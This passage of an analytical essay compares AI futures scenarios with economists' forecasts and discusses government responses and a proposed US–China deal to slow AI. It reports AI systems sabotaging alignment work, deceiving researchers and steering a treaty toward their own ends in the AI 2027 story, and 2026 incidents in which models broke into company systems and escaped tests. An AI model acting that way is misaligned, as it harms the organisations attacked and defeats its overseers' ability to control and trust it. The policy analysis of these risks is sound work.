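Mainstream economic forecasts are very different. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts on AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast the American economy both without any assumption about AI progress and assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress up to 2030. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, so it predates the major mathematical proofs of 2026.

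Economists expected AI to improve considerably by 2030 but the economy to stay close to its historical trends, with growth of about 2.5 percent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary says that they gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance and moderate progress 47 percent. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists what economists thought would follow:

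| If AI progress is rapid | 2025 (actual) | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per year | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Growth of total factor productivity per year | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

*Total factor productivity* measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In these forecasts, productivity growth rises by 1.5 percentage points, but output growth rises by only 1.1 points, partly because fewer people work. That leaves little room for income from robots to fund more robots. Economists appear to expect AI to make the existing economy more efficient, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI to supply a new and rapidly growing workforce.

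If the American economy grew 3.5 percent a year instead of 2.5, it would be about a quarter larger by 2050. At the average pace in *AI 2040*, the world economy grows by a quarter in about five months.

Some of the forecast change in employment has little to do with AI. Economists expected 59.2 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress was slow, 57 percent if it was moderate and 55 percent if it was rapid, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Almost half of the fall from today's 62.6 percent to 55 percent would therefore happen even with slow progress, probably because the population is ageing. Economists were very uncertain about the rapid case, with a range from 45.5 to 61 percent.

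Karger and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement among experts comes from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, rather than about how fast AI will improve. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on an economics blog, quotes the finding that differences between the capability scenarios account for only 5.2 percent of the variance. Two economists who expect the same AI in 2030 can therefore give very different forecasts for 2050, and news of a more capable model will do little to bring their forecasts closer.

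The 5.2 percent figure may understate how much capability matters. The respondents considered the rapid scenario unlikely, and people find it hard to reason seriously about a future they don't expect. The scenario also describes what AI can do by 2030 but not how many robots exist or what they cost, so an economist could accept it fully and still assume there would be too few robots to change the growth rate.

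Moll and Imas (2026) give a more recent version of the economists' view in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They concede more about AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline, which would be remarkable for a rich country. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They are responding to people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has spoken of 10 to 15 percent growth, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who recommends planning for economies that double in a year.

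### How quickly will people adopt AI?

Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with long delays. The fullest case for such delays is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing a technology, building useful products with it, and organisations slowly changing how they work. Electric motors are the usual precedent. Factories gained little at first from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned the buildings around many small motors and workers learned new routines.

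In slides published by the World Bank on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will arrive "over decades" and that, for the role of labour, "everything will change yet mostly stay the same". He recommends policies that make society more resilient and help AI spread, which fit a forecast of gradual change better than one of an intelligence explosion in 2029. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, quotes Narayanan and his co-author as rejecting *technological determinism*, the idea that a technology itself determines how society will use it.

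In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay on their website, AI as Normal Technology. Interest in their work had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. They found this strange, because one update to one product should not change anyone's view of AI's whole trajectory, and suggested that readers persuaded by GPT-5's release might have misunderstood the thesis. By the same reasoning, AI's successes in 2026 don't undermine the thesis. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows what AI can do, but the thesis is mainly about how long hospitals, courts and manufacturers will take to use it.

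People who expect faster adoption reply that AI, unlike electric motors, can do much of the work of adoption itself. A sufficiently capable AI system could study how a company works, write the software to fit itself in and train the staff. A system that does a remote worker's whole job might require even fewer changes, because companies already know how to hire remote workers. Where old companies are slow to change, new ones can start without the old routines.

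In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *AI in 2040*, participants said AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks had not appeared so far. They discussed economic growth of 10 percent a year by 2035, and joked that economists would find that figure insanely high and AI researchers would find it insanely low. One participant said their forecasting breaks down by 2040.

Rapid early use is weaker evidence against the essay's argument than it seems, because the argument concerns the changes that come afterwards. An employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon without changing anything else about the company. Some delays also have nothing to do with a shortage of skilled labour. A regulator may want years of safety data, and a professional body may not want machines to do its members' jobs at all. AI could reduce the paperwork in both cases without necessarily shortening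 the wait. The two sides' predictions should start to differ within a few years. If capable AI helps companies reorganise, the delay between a new ability and its effect on productivity should shrink with each generation of models.

### Could people lose influence gradually?

If AI takes over most work, it may change who holds power as well as who earns money. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that even incremental progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe, as people slowly lose influence over the systems that run society. In their view, current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, even without a single breakthrough or an AI system that has hostile goals or seizes control.

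The argument is that powerful institutions have reason to treat people well because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need staff and paying customers. People can therefore harm institutions that ignore them by striking, emigrating, refusing to serve or taking their money elsewhere. If AI does the work, a government can fund itself by taxing data centres and keep order with machines, so it depends on its citizens much less, though it may still respect them.

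Each step towards that position can make sense for whoever takes it. A company that replaces staff with AI cuts its costs, and a rival that refuses may go out of business. A ministry that lets AI draft its rules gets them faster. The changes also reinforce one another, because people with less economic influence find it harder to win political protection, and without that protection they lose economic influence faster.

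States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Many of them tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built earlier can survive when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes. The citizen's dividend in *AI 2040* would be an extreme test of this, because nearly every household would depend on a payment that the government controls.

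The main objection is that people would notice they were losing influence while they could still stop it. They would have votes, property and courts, and if the AI systems were aligned, they could ask those systems for warnings and advice. People would lose all influence only if every one of these protections failed while the AI systems kept doing what they were told. Kulveit and his co-authors can answer that noticing is not enough, because a country that restrains its companies may fall behind one that does not. That is why they call for international coordination as well as regulation and research. Their answer is persuasive about competition between countries, but less so about a large economy whose voters want to tax AI and share the proceeds.

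*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the argument on different grounds, pointing out that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a strong assumption if millions of people are losing their jobs and their say in politics. They might elect a government that bans some kinds of automation, or cause enough disorder to halt the building of data centres. A temporary halt would not refute the argument, but an account that leaves out such reactions omits the period when people have both a strong motive to resist and the power to do so.

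The argument's strength depends on the economic forecasts. The economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress imply that about half of American adults would still have jobs in 2050, and a government would still need those workers. In *AI 2040*, nearly everyone stops working within about a decade, so people would have to secure their influence in law before they lost the power to withhold their labour.

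## How do scenarios predict what governments will do?

Governments respond to AI progress, and their responses change its pace, so a scenario writer cannot hold policy fixed for fifteen years. Some writers split the story where a government has to choose. Others vary the level of international cooperation across a set of scenarios, ask people to play the governments in a game, or assume that one government chooses well and work out what follows. In 2025 and 2026, real governments acted earlier than they do in the most detailed scenarios, but in much smaller steps.

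### Why the response is hard to predict

An impressive new AI system can give a government reason to restrict it, if officials fear the system itself, or to speed up development, if they fear that a rival will build a better one. Even a forecaster who knew what AI could do in 2032 would not know which fear would have more influence on policy.

Each government also reacts to the others. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that China may race or hold back depending partly on how fast its leaders think AI is improving and how hard they think it will be to catch up with the United States. US export controls can make catching up harder or easier.

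Governments will change too. The US will hold four presidential elections by the end of 2040. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies today. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on the LEAP panel sees a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of those eight will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Panellists who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

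### Two endings from one vote

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues deal with the uncertainty by writing out both outcomes of a single decision. In the story's September 2027, an older AI system, Agent-3, finds that copies of OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, do better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to the copies, which may indicate that Agent-4 has been sabotaging that work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover more than its work requires. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. The human safety researchers set out their concerns in a memo and ask OpenBrain to freeze Agent-4, but the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind.

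A whistleblower then leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain has become too powerful, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Some researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned and that the whole project depends on it. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead, unless the US sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

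In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and humanity goes extinct. In the slowdown ending, two votes change because of public pressure and the members' own fears, so the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and humanity survives.

The committee gets conclusive evidence only if it votes to slow down. Outside researchers then question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and persuade the company to shut the system down. In the race ending, a few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem. The danger becomes clear in this story only because leaders acted, so it would be a mistake to assume that leaders will act once the danger is clear.

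The United States and China also miss chances to cooperate. In the slowdown ending, diplomats in December 2027 consider a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the technology for checking on the other, so they don't yet agree on anything. The race ending includes a treaty in 2029, but the two countries' misaligned AI systems design it to benefit themselves.

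A branch like this gives a believable reason for each outcome, but no probability. It also covers very few of the possible outcomes. If a government made just one yes-or-no decision a year, there would be 32,768 possible histories after fifteen years.

### Cooperation as one factor among several

A set of exploratory scenarios avoids this problem by leaving out most of the decisions and describing a few contrasting results. In the British set, one of the six factors is global cooperation, which covers how far countries will work together on AI and whether competition and military use will make conflict worse. More than 70 experts helped with the original version. The Government Office for Science describes the five scenarios in the 2026 update as follows:

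| Scenario | AI progress to 2030 | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Little disruption; security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Considerable job losses; security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | An economic boom; international standards keep most systems secure |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Widespread job losses; most profits go overseas |
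| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | Strong growth and job losses; a race pushes safety aside |

The only scenario with a takeoff also has countries racing. An official would have to write a separate scenario to test a British policy against a takeoff that the US and China managed together, which is roughly the subject of *AI 2040*.

CFG built its set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers began with 25 factors, narrowed them to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have adopted a binding framework that restricts AI development above some threshold. Another is whether the American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects, for example with investments above $10 billion, to gain a decisive advantage over each other.

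Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* presents five core scenarios, which differ first in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly.

CFG's researchers thought that the US and China would not enter an arms race unless AI could speed up AI research at least threefold. This judgement alone excluded 128 of the 512 combinations. They also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse matters more to policymakers. A missing combination is therefore not necessarily one they considered unlikely.

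The method also explains little about why governments act. CFG's researchers recognised that a public backlash or an economic crisis could affect the chances of an international agreement or the pace of AI development, but they treated such events as causes of their nine factors and left them out of the combinations. A policymaker can use the scenarios to see what a treaty might change, but needs a story more like *AI 2027* to see how a treaty might come about.

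### Asking people to play the governments

Scenario writers can also have other people make the government's decisions. RAND runs exercises called Day After AGI, which simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior group of the US National Security Council. Participants face a crisis, discuss options their staff present and recommend a response to the president. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, each lasting about two hours, and more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

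In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from US intelligence that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for direct government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

Participants had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and identified ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. But those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's, while those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an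 understanding with China.

How participants defined AGI also mattered, because it affected how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures.

The AI Futures Project's exercise covers more of the story. Between 8 and 14 people play for four hours, starting from April 2027 in *AI 2027*, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the results of more than 30 runs. Most ended with superintelligence, which was sometimes aligned. Every run included cyberattacks, China sometimes invaded Taiwan, and a few runs escalated to a third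 world war. In some runs, the governments did very little and the leading company ended up with the power.

Games like these are useful for learning what decision-makers would need to know and which options people think of under pressure. They are much weaker evidence of how often each outcome would happen. The organisers choose the crisis, and the players have no voters, courts or party colleagues to worry about. RAND's participants also only give advice, which a real president can ignore. Superintelligence arrives often in the AI Futures Project's exercise partly because AI already automates coding at the start. The project's exercises also informed *AI 2027*, so their agreement with it is not independent support.

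Including senior officials among the players helps with some of these problems. A later RAND report, also called *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), describes ten runs of a scenario about biological threats with 119 participants, some of them senior officials. Such people know what a real meeting is like and may one day attend one about AGI. Even so, people in Two Moonshots who were given the same facts recommended opposite policies, which is its most useful finding for a scenario writer. That makes the close vote in *AI 2027* more believable, but it also means that a forecast of policy depends on who holds office.

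### Assuming that one government chooses well

*AI 2040* avoids predicting American policy by having the United States make good choices. In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, several "Mythos moments" in the late 2020s, named after a powerful model that Anthropic held back from release, convince the US government that it is losing control. Analysts still warn that China will gain a dangerous advantage if America slows down alone, so a "hypothetical wise statesman president" proposes joint regulation to China, and China agrees. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the authors call their approach "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by working out in detail how it might go.

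The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Friedman thinks the US and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should stay ahead. The AI 2040 plan gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which could persuade Beijing but would be hard to sell in Washington. A deal that kept a large American lead would be easier to sell in Washington but harder to sell in Beijing.

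Friedman thinks the scenario oversimplifies politics in both countries, because its plan assumes that America can command industry as China does and that China is as open to scrutiny as America. An American president cannot quickly reorganise an industry whose laboratories and data centres are privately owned. Congress controls legislation and spending, courts decide property disputes, states influence energy and construction, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. The authors expect the Chinese Communist Party to change its policy once it understands what is at stake, but Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect.

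The AI Futures Project defends Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one it considers "plausible enough to aim for". According to Friedman, its authors individually put the plan's chances at 3 to 15 percent. Rodriguez and Cox report a slightly higher range, which also covers similar plans.

This defence answers the complaint that the plan is unlikely, since people can reasonably recommend unlikely things. It works less well for China, because the authors say that every country except the US behaves as it naturally would. China's agreement is therefore a prediction, and Friedman gives good reasons to doubt it. How well the defence works for the US depends largely on what counts as making good choices. A wise president would still face Congress and the courts, so the plan would need either many wise people in office at once or a crisis alarming enough to overcome officials'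 disagreements.

A reader commenting below the AI Futures Project's launch post makes nearly the opposite criticism. The reader notes that the United States once banned alcohol outright, and expects an angry public to favour the simplest policy on offer, a government takeover of AI companies. On this view, American politics could move as fast as Plan A requires, but towards a more drastic policy that would not leave the companies private.

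### When will a government restrict a model?

The LEAP panel has made a narrower forecast that people will be able to score. In May and June 2026, it estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. If none of the three has done so by 2028, these answers imply about a one-in-three chance that one will by 2030.

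Panellists who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that AI had already reached dangerous capabilities. They also pointed to the powers the European Commission was about to gain under the EU's AI Act. Panellists who expected a later date thought that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its release.

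On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not meet the definition in the panel's forecast because Anthropic had already released both models. The forecast therefore does not cover every forceful intervention a government might make.

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

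The June order also casts doubt on an assumption behind the AI Futures Project's exercise, which starts in April 2027 partly because its designers consider major government intervention unlikely before anyone has built an automated research engineer. Readers may disagree about whether the order was major, but it came well before the project's forecast dates for AI that can replace human researchers. It also reversed the direction of American policy, which the Government Office for Science describes as having moved from prioritising safety to a largely unregulated, growth-first approach intended to secure global leadership.

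The public alarm of 2026 began with disclosures by the AI companies themselves, rather than with a whistleblower, as in *AI 2027*. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the leading AI companies wanted the government to step in with neutral guidance, so that a slowdown could be verified and every company held to the same rules. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain's chief executive only pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that lets the company continue at almost full speed.

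Europe has also had more power than in the scenario, where its leaders can do little except accuse the US and hold summits demanding a pause. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for AI developers, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's breaches. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

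The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' systems escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. An exemption that few people noticed when the law passed could affect the outcome more than European leaders' views on AI, and scenario writers can hardly anticipate such details ten years ahead.

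The US and China began talking about AI sooner than *AI 2027* suggested. In the scenario, Chinese approaches to American diplomats are still unsuccessful in August 2027. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, so public statements alone would have been a poor guide to American policy that month.

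After a summit in Washington later that week, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that a further meeting is planned by November under the title "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

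The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining the term. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that both leaders wanted humans to always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

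Rivalry continued alongside the talks. The US tightened limits on advanced chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. A scenario that places the world at one point between cooperation and conflict describes a month like that poorly. CFG's separate questions about a treaty and an arms race fit it better, although the guardrails fall far short of a binding agreement among 20 countries.

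China's policy also looked different from the one in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the Chinese government is sending about 80 percent of its new AI chips to a single guarded site by late 2026. According to Roytburg, the real government was using open-source AI to court other countries in September 2026. It could do both, but sharing models widely is an odd strategy for a government that expects a secret race to be decisive.

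The steps so far resemble the gradual approach that Friedman recommends, which includes crisis hotlines and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. They are also compatible with *AI 2040*, where the deal is still three years away and could well begin with modest talks. But neither government has described anything that would limit its AI's capabilities. Plan A will look more realistic if one of them accepts a limit that requires some sacrifice, such as letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

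## Could an international agreement to slow AI last long enough?

The deal in *AI 2040* has to last about eleven years, from 2029 until the handover in 2040. Friedman reports that *AI 2040*'s own analysis gives the deal a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. *AI 2040* recommends it anyway, because it predicts that an unrestrained race would end much worse and that a complete halt would be even less stable.

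### The terms of the deal

Neither government trusts the other, so the authors looked for terms that would work even if each side cheated whenever it could. Most of the steps appear in Astral Codex Ten's introduction to the plan:

1. The US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can restrict sales to licensed customers and send inspectors to check.
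2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too big and power-hungry to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors estimate that the governments would find 98.5 percent.
3. Large-scale AI research, including the training of new models, stops for about six months in 2029, according to *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario.
4. The chips move to licensed data centres, where auditors and monitoring equipment from the other side can see what they are doing.
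5. Companies publish their algorithms but keep their model *weights* closed. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on hidden chips.
6. From the early 2030s, both governments raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same time and at the same rate, until they pause in the middle of the decade.
7. Each country builds its data centres where the other can destroy them.

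*Plan A* calls its last step *mutually assured compute destruction*, after the nuclear doctrine. Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, describes how it would work. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's would be in Canada, within America's. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep running. If China caught the US breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia, and the US could do the same to China's.

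Other countries would join later. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours podcast interview, each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. The first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is behind schedule. The scenario allows about three years to get from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement.

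### How likely is a deal like this?

The authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers a condition that is much easier to meet, which is any treaty between the two that controls or monitors AI development. In 2025 forecasters gave a 17 percent chance of such a treaty by 2030, 25 percent by 2035 and 42 percent by 2040. Plan A would count as one, so anyone who accepts these figures should give it well under a 17 percent chance by 2030.

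Nuclear history offers some hope for an international agreement, but suggests that reaching one could take a long time. Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a blog post that largely endorses Plan A, compares it with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The post argues that the Baruch Plan was not hopelessly far from working, but describes the long delay before an actual nuclear deal as worrying. The US and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their long-range nuclear weapons until 1972.

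Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match the rules. Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing it in the US would also slow it in China. This plan would be easier to start than a grand bargain, but the argument for it weakens the scenario's premise that the US would give China a dangerous advantage by slowing down alone.

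### How long would governments keep to it?

Astral Codex Ten describes three limits on how long any such deal would be useful: governments may abandon it, someone may build dangerous AI with hidden chips, and training may come to need so little computing power that inspectors can no longer find it.

The political clock is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose the deal has the same chance of collapsing every year. Compounding the yearly chances of survival, as for the risk of nuclear war earlier, gives:

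| Yearly chance of collapse | Deal survives to 2035 | Deal survives to 2040 | Time until collapse is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 80% | 34 years |
| 5% | 74% | 57% | 14 years |
| 10% | 53% | 31% | 7 years |

The authors' 48 percent chance that a deal fails within ten years is equivalent to about 6.3 percent a year, which leaves a 49 percent chance that the deal lasts until 2040. If their 5 to 20 percent estimate covers only whether a deal starts, the chance that one starts and lasts until then is roughly 2 to 10 percent.

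Real arms control agreements have had very different lifetimes:

| Agreement | Start | End | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | US withdrew in 2002 | 30 years |
| START I, followed by New START | Signed in 1991 | Russia suspended New START in 2023; it expired in 2026 | 32 to 35 years |
| Iran nuclear deal | Took effect in 2016 | US withdrew in 2018 | About 2 years |

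The START treaties limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. CISAC's *New START's Final Year* notes that START I allowed each side up to 6,000 warheads and New START only 1,550. A pair of AI treaties that lasted as long as these two would run for three times the length of Plan A. An AI treaty that collapsed as quickly as the Iran deal would end in 2031.

These three are too few to give a reliable average, and all of them have ended. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, but UIAMP's *The Potential Extension of New START* describes two more agreements that failed within a few years of each other. The treaty banning American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, with each side accusing the other of violations. The US left the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights in 2020, and Russia followed in 2022. Agreements between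 the same rivals tend to fail together, so these failures are not independent evidence about how long a treaty lasts.

### Why a constant yearly risk may mislead

The risk could fall over time. One of the scenario's authors puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment at 35 to 40 percent in the first five years alone. Combined with 48 percent over ten years, that implies a yearly risk of about 9 percent at first and less than 4 percent later. Bayesian Investor expects the technology for detecting cheating to be weak when the deal starts but to improve considerably, which would reduce the risk. In *AI 2040*, reliable lie detectors for people are available in the late 2030s, so any leader who refuses a test looks guilty. Bayesian Investor gives a roughly 70 percent chance that lie detection will work in time.

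But the risk could also rise, because a treaty reflects the balance of power when governments sign it. Geneva Graduate Institute's *Treaty Uncertainty Nuclear Risks After New START* (2026) argues that New START came out of circumstances that no longer existed when it expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026), the Trump administration said China's nuclear build-up had made limits agreed only with Russia obsolete. *AI 2040* plans for a larger shift, in which dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so an agreement that begins between two governments has to satisfy many more by the end.

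Changes of government also concentrate the risk in a few years. The Iran deal ended under a president who had campaigned against it. A deal signed in 2029 would face new or re-elected American presidents in 2033 and 2037. If each had a one-in-five chance of abandoning it and nobody else did, the deal would have a 64 percent chance of reaching 2040. A steady risk of 4 percent a year gives the same result, but when the risk is concentrated, someone watching the deal would see years of calm and might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

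An AI deal could also fail without formally ending. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it stopped inspections but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States could still use satellites to count many of Russia's missile silos and submarines. Satellite images cannot show what the chips in a data centre are training, so an AI treaty without inspections would be worth very little.

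### What could a covert project do with hidden chips?

A *covert project* is secret AI development that breaches an agreement. Astral Codex Ten describes a calculation in which each side hides as many chips as it can, about 1.5 percent of its total, and uses them to build military AI. Under these assumptions, a covert project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

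Without the deal, superintelligence would have come in 2030, only a year after the pause. A covert project would take longer because it would have much less compute. In a discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's introduction to the plan, one of the plan's authors estimates that even a competent covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to get research help from legal AI systems, because inspectors monitor how people use them.

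A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Davidson reports the authors' estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By the same rule, a thirtieth of the compute makes it about 11 times slower, so one year of work would take about 11 years. But if ten times as much compute makes research only three times faster, the same work would take about five years. Bayesian Investor argues more generally that the case against covert projects depends on plausible but uncertain guesses about how much compute they would need.

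China also has more to fear from cheating than the US does. Davidson puts the US share of the world's compute before a deal at 80 percent and China's at 8 percent. If each hid 1.5 percent of its chips, the American project would have ten times as much compute as the Chinese one and, by the authors' rule, would work about five times as fast. Whistleblowers might make an American project harder to hide, but China would be unwise to count on that.

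Open research helps covert projects, because they can copy every published algorithm. The deal therefore steers companies towards improving AI through larger training runs, which need data centres that a covert project cannot copy from published research.

### When does training become too cheap to police?

Chips and algorithms improve every year. Once a university has enough computing power to train a dangerous system, either government could hide several such projects, and inspections would no longer be strong evidence of compliance. The authors expect this within a few decades. Astral Codex Ten adds that some cheap measures could slow these improvements, but that stopping them might require authoritarian methods or much slower economic growth.

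The date depends heavily on how fast the number of chips needed for a training run falls. If a run that now needs a million chips needs half as many every two years, it will still take about 31,000 chips after a decade and about 30 after three decades, which fits the authors' estimate. If the number falls by two-thirds each year, the run will need only about 17 chips after ten years.

The deal therefore has to slow research into more efficient algorithms. Publication removes some of companies' incentive to do this research, since they can no longer keep discoveries to themselves. Governments can also forbid companies to use a dangerous discovery, but they cannot make anyone forget it. An academic who found a much cheaper way to train AI would publish it under the plan's rules.

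Another reason to limit the delay, even if nobody cheats, is that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen in the meantime, and advanced AI might have helped to prevent it. Scott Alexander thinks this risk is acceptable for a delay of decades but not centuries.

### Disputes, China and surveillance

Even a deal that nobody secretly breaks can fail if its members disagree about what it permits. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for explaining how each country could destroy the other's compute but not how the two would settle an ordinary disagreement. In its example, taken from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators consider this safe, but American regulators want to ban it because safety tests take place before release. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after bargaining,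 threats and shouting, Xi accepts a ban that covers both countries.

The critique objects that treaties exist to replace this kind of bargaining with rules. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for disputes so that the stronger country does not simply get its way. Governments would hesitate to put much of their economy within a rival's reach without knowing what procedure must be followed before anyone uses that power. The missing procedure is also hard to design, because neither country would accept a rule that gave the other the deciding vote.

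An AI Futures Project author replies that the team debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author adds that even open research and mutual vulnerability, with everything else decided case by case, would improve on the present situation. This is a reasonable argument that the deal would be better than a race, but it does not explain why two governments would sign it. The critic responds that a country might also destroy the other's compute for unrelated reasons, for instance because its own economy depended less on AI. Radar can confirm a missile launch, but a warning of dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree. Friedman suggests narrower first commitments, outside arbitration and notice periods for withdrawal, which would provide some of what is missing.

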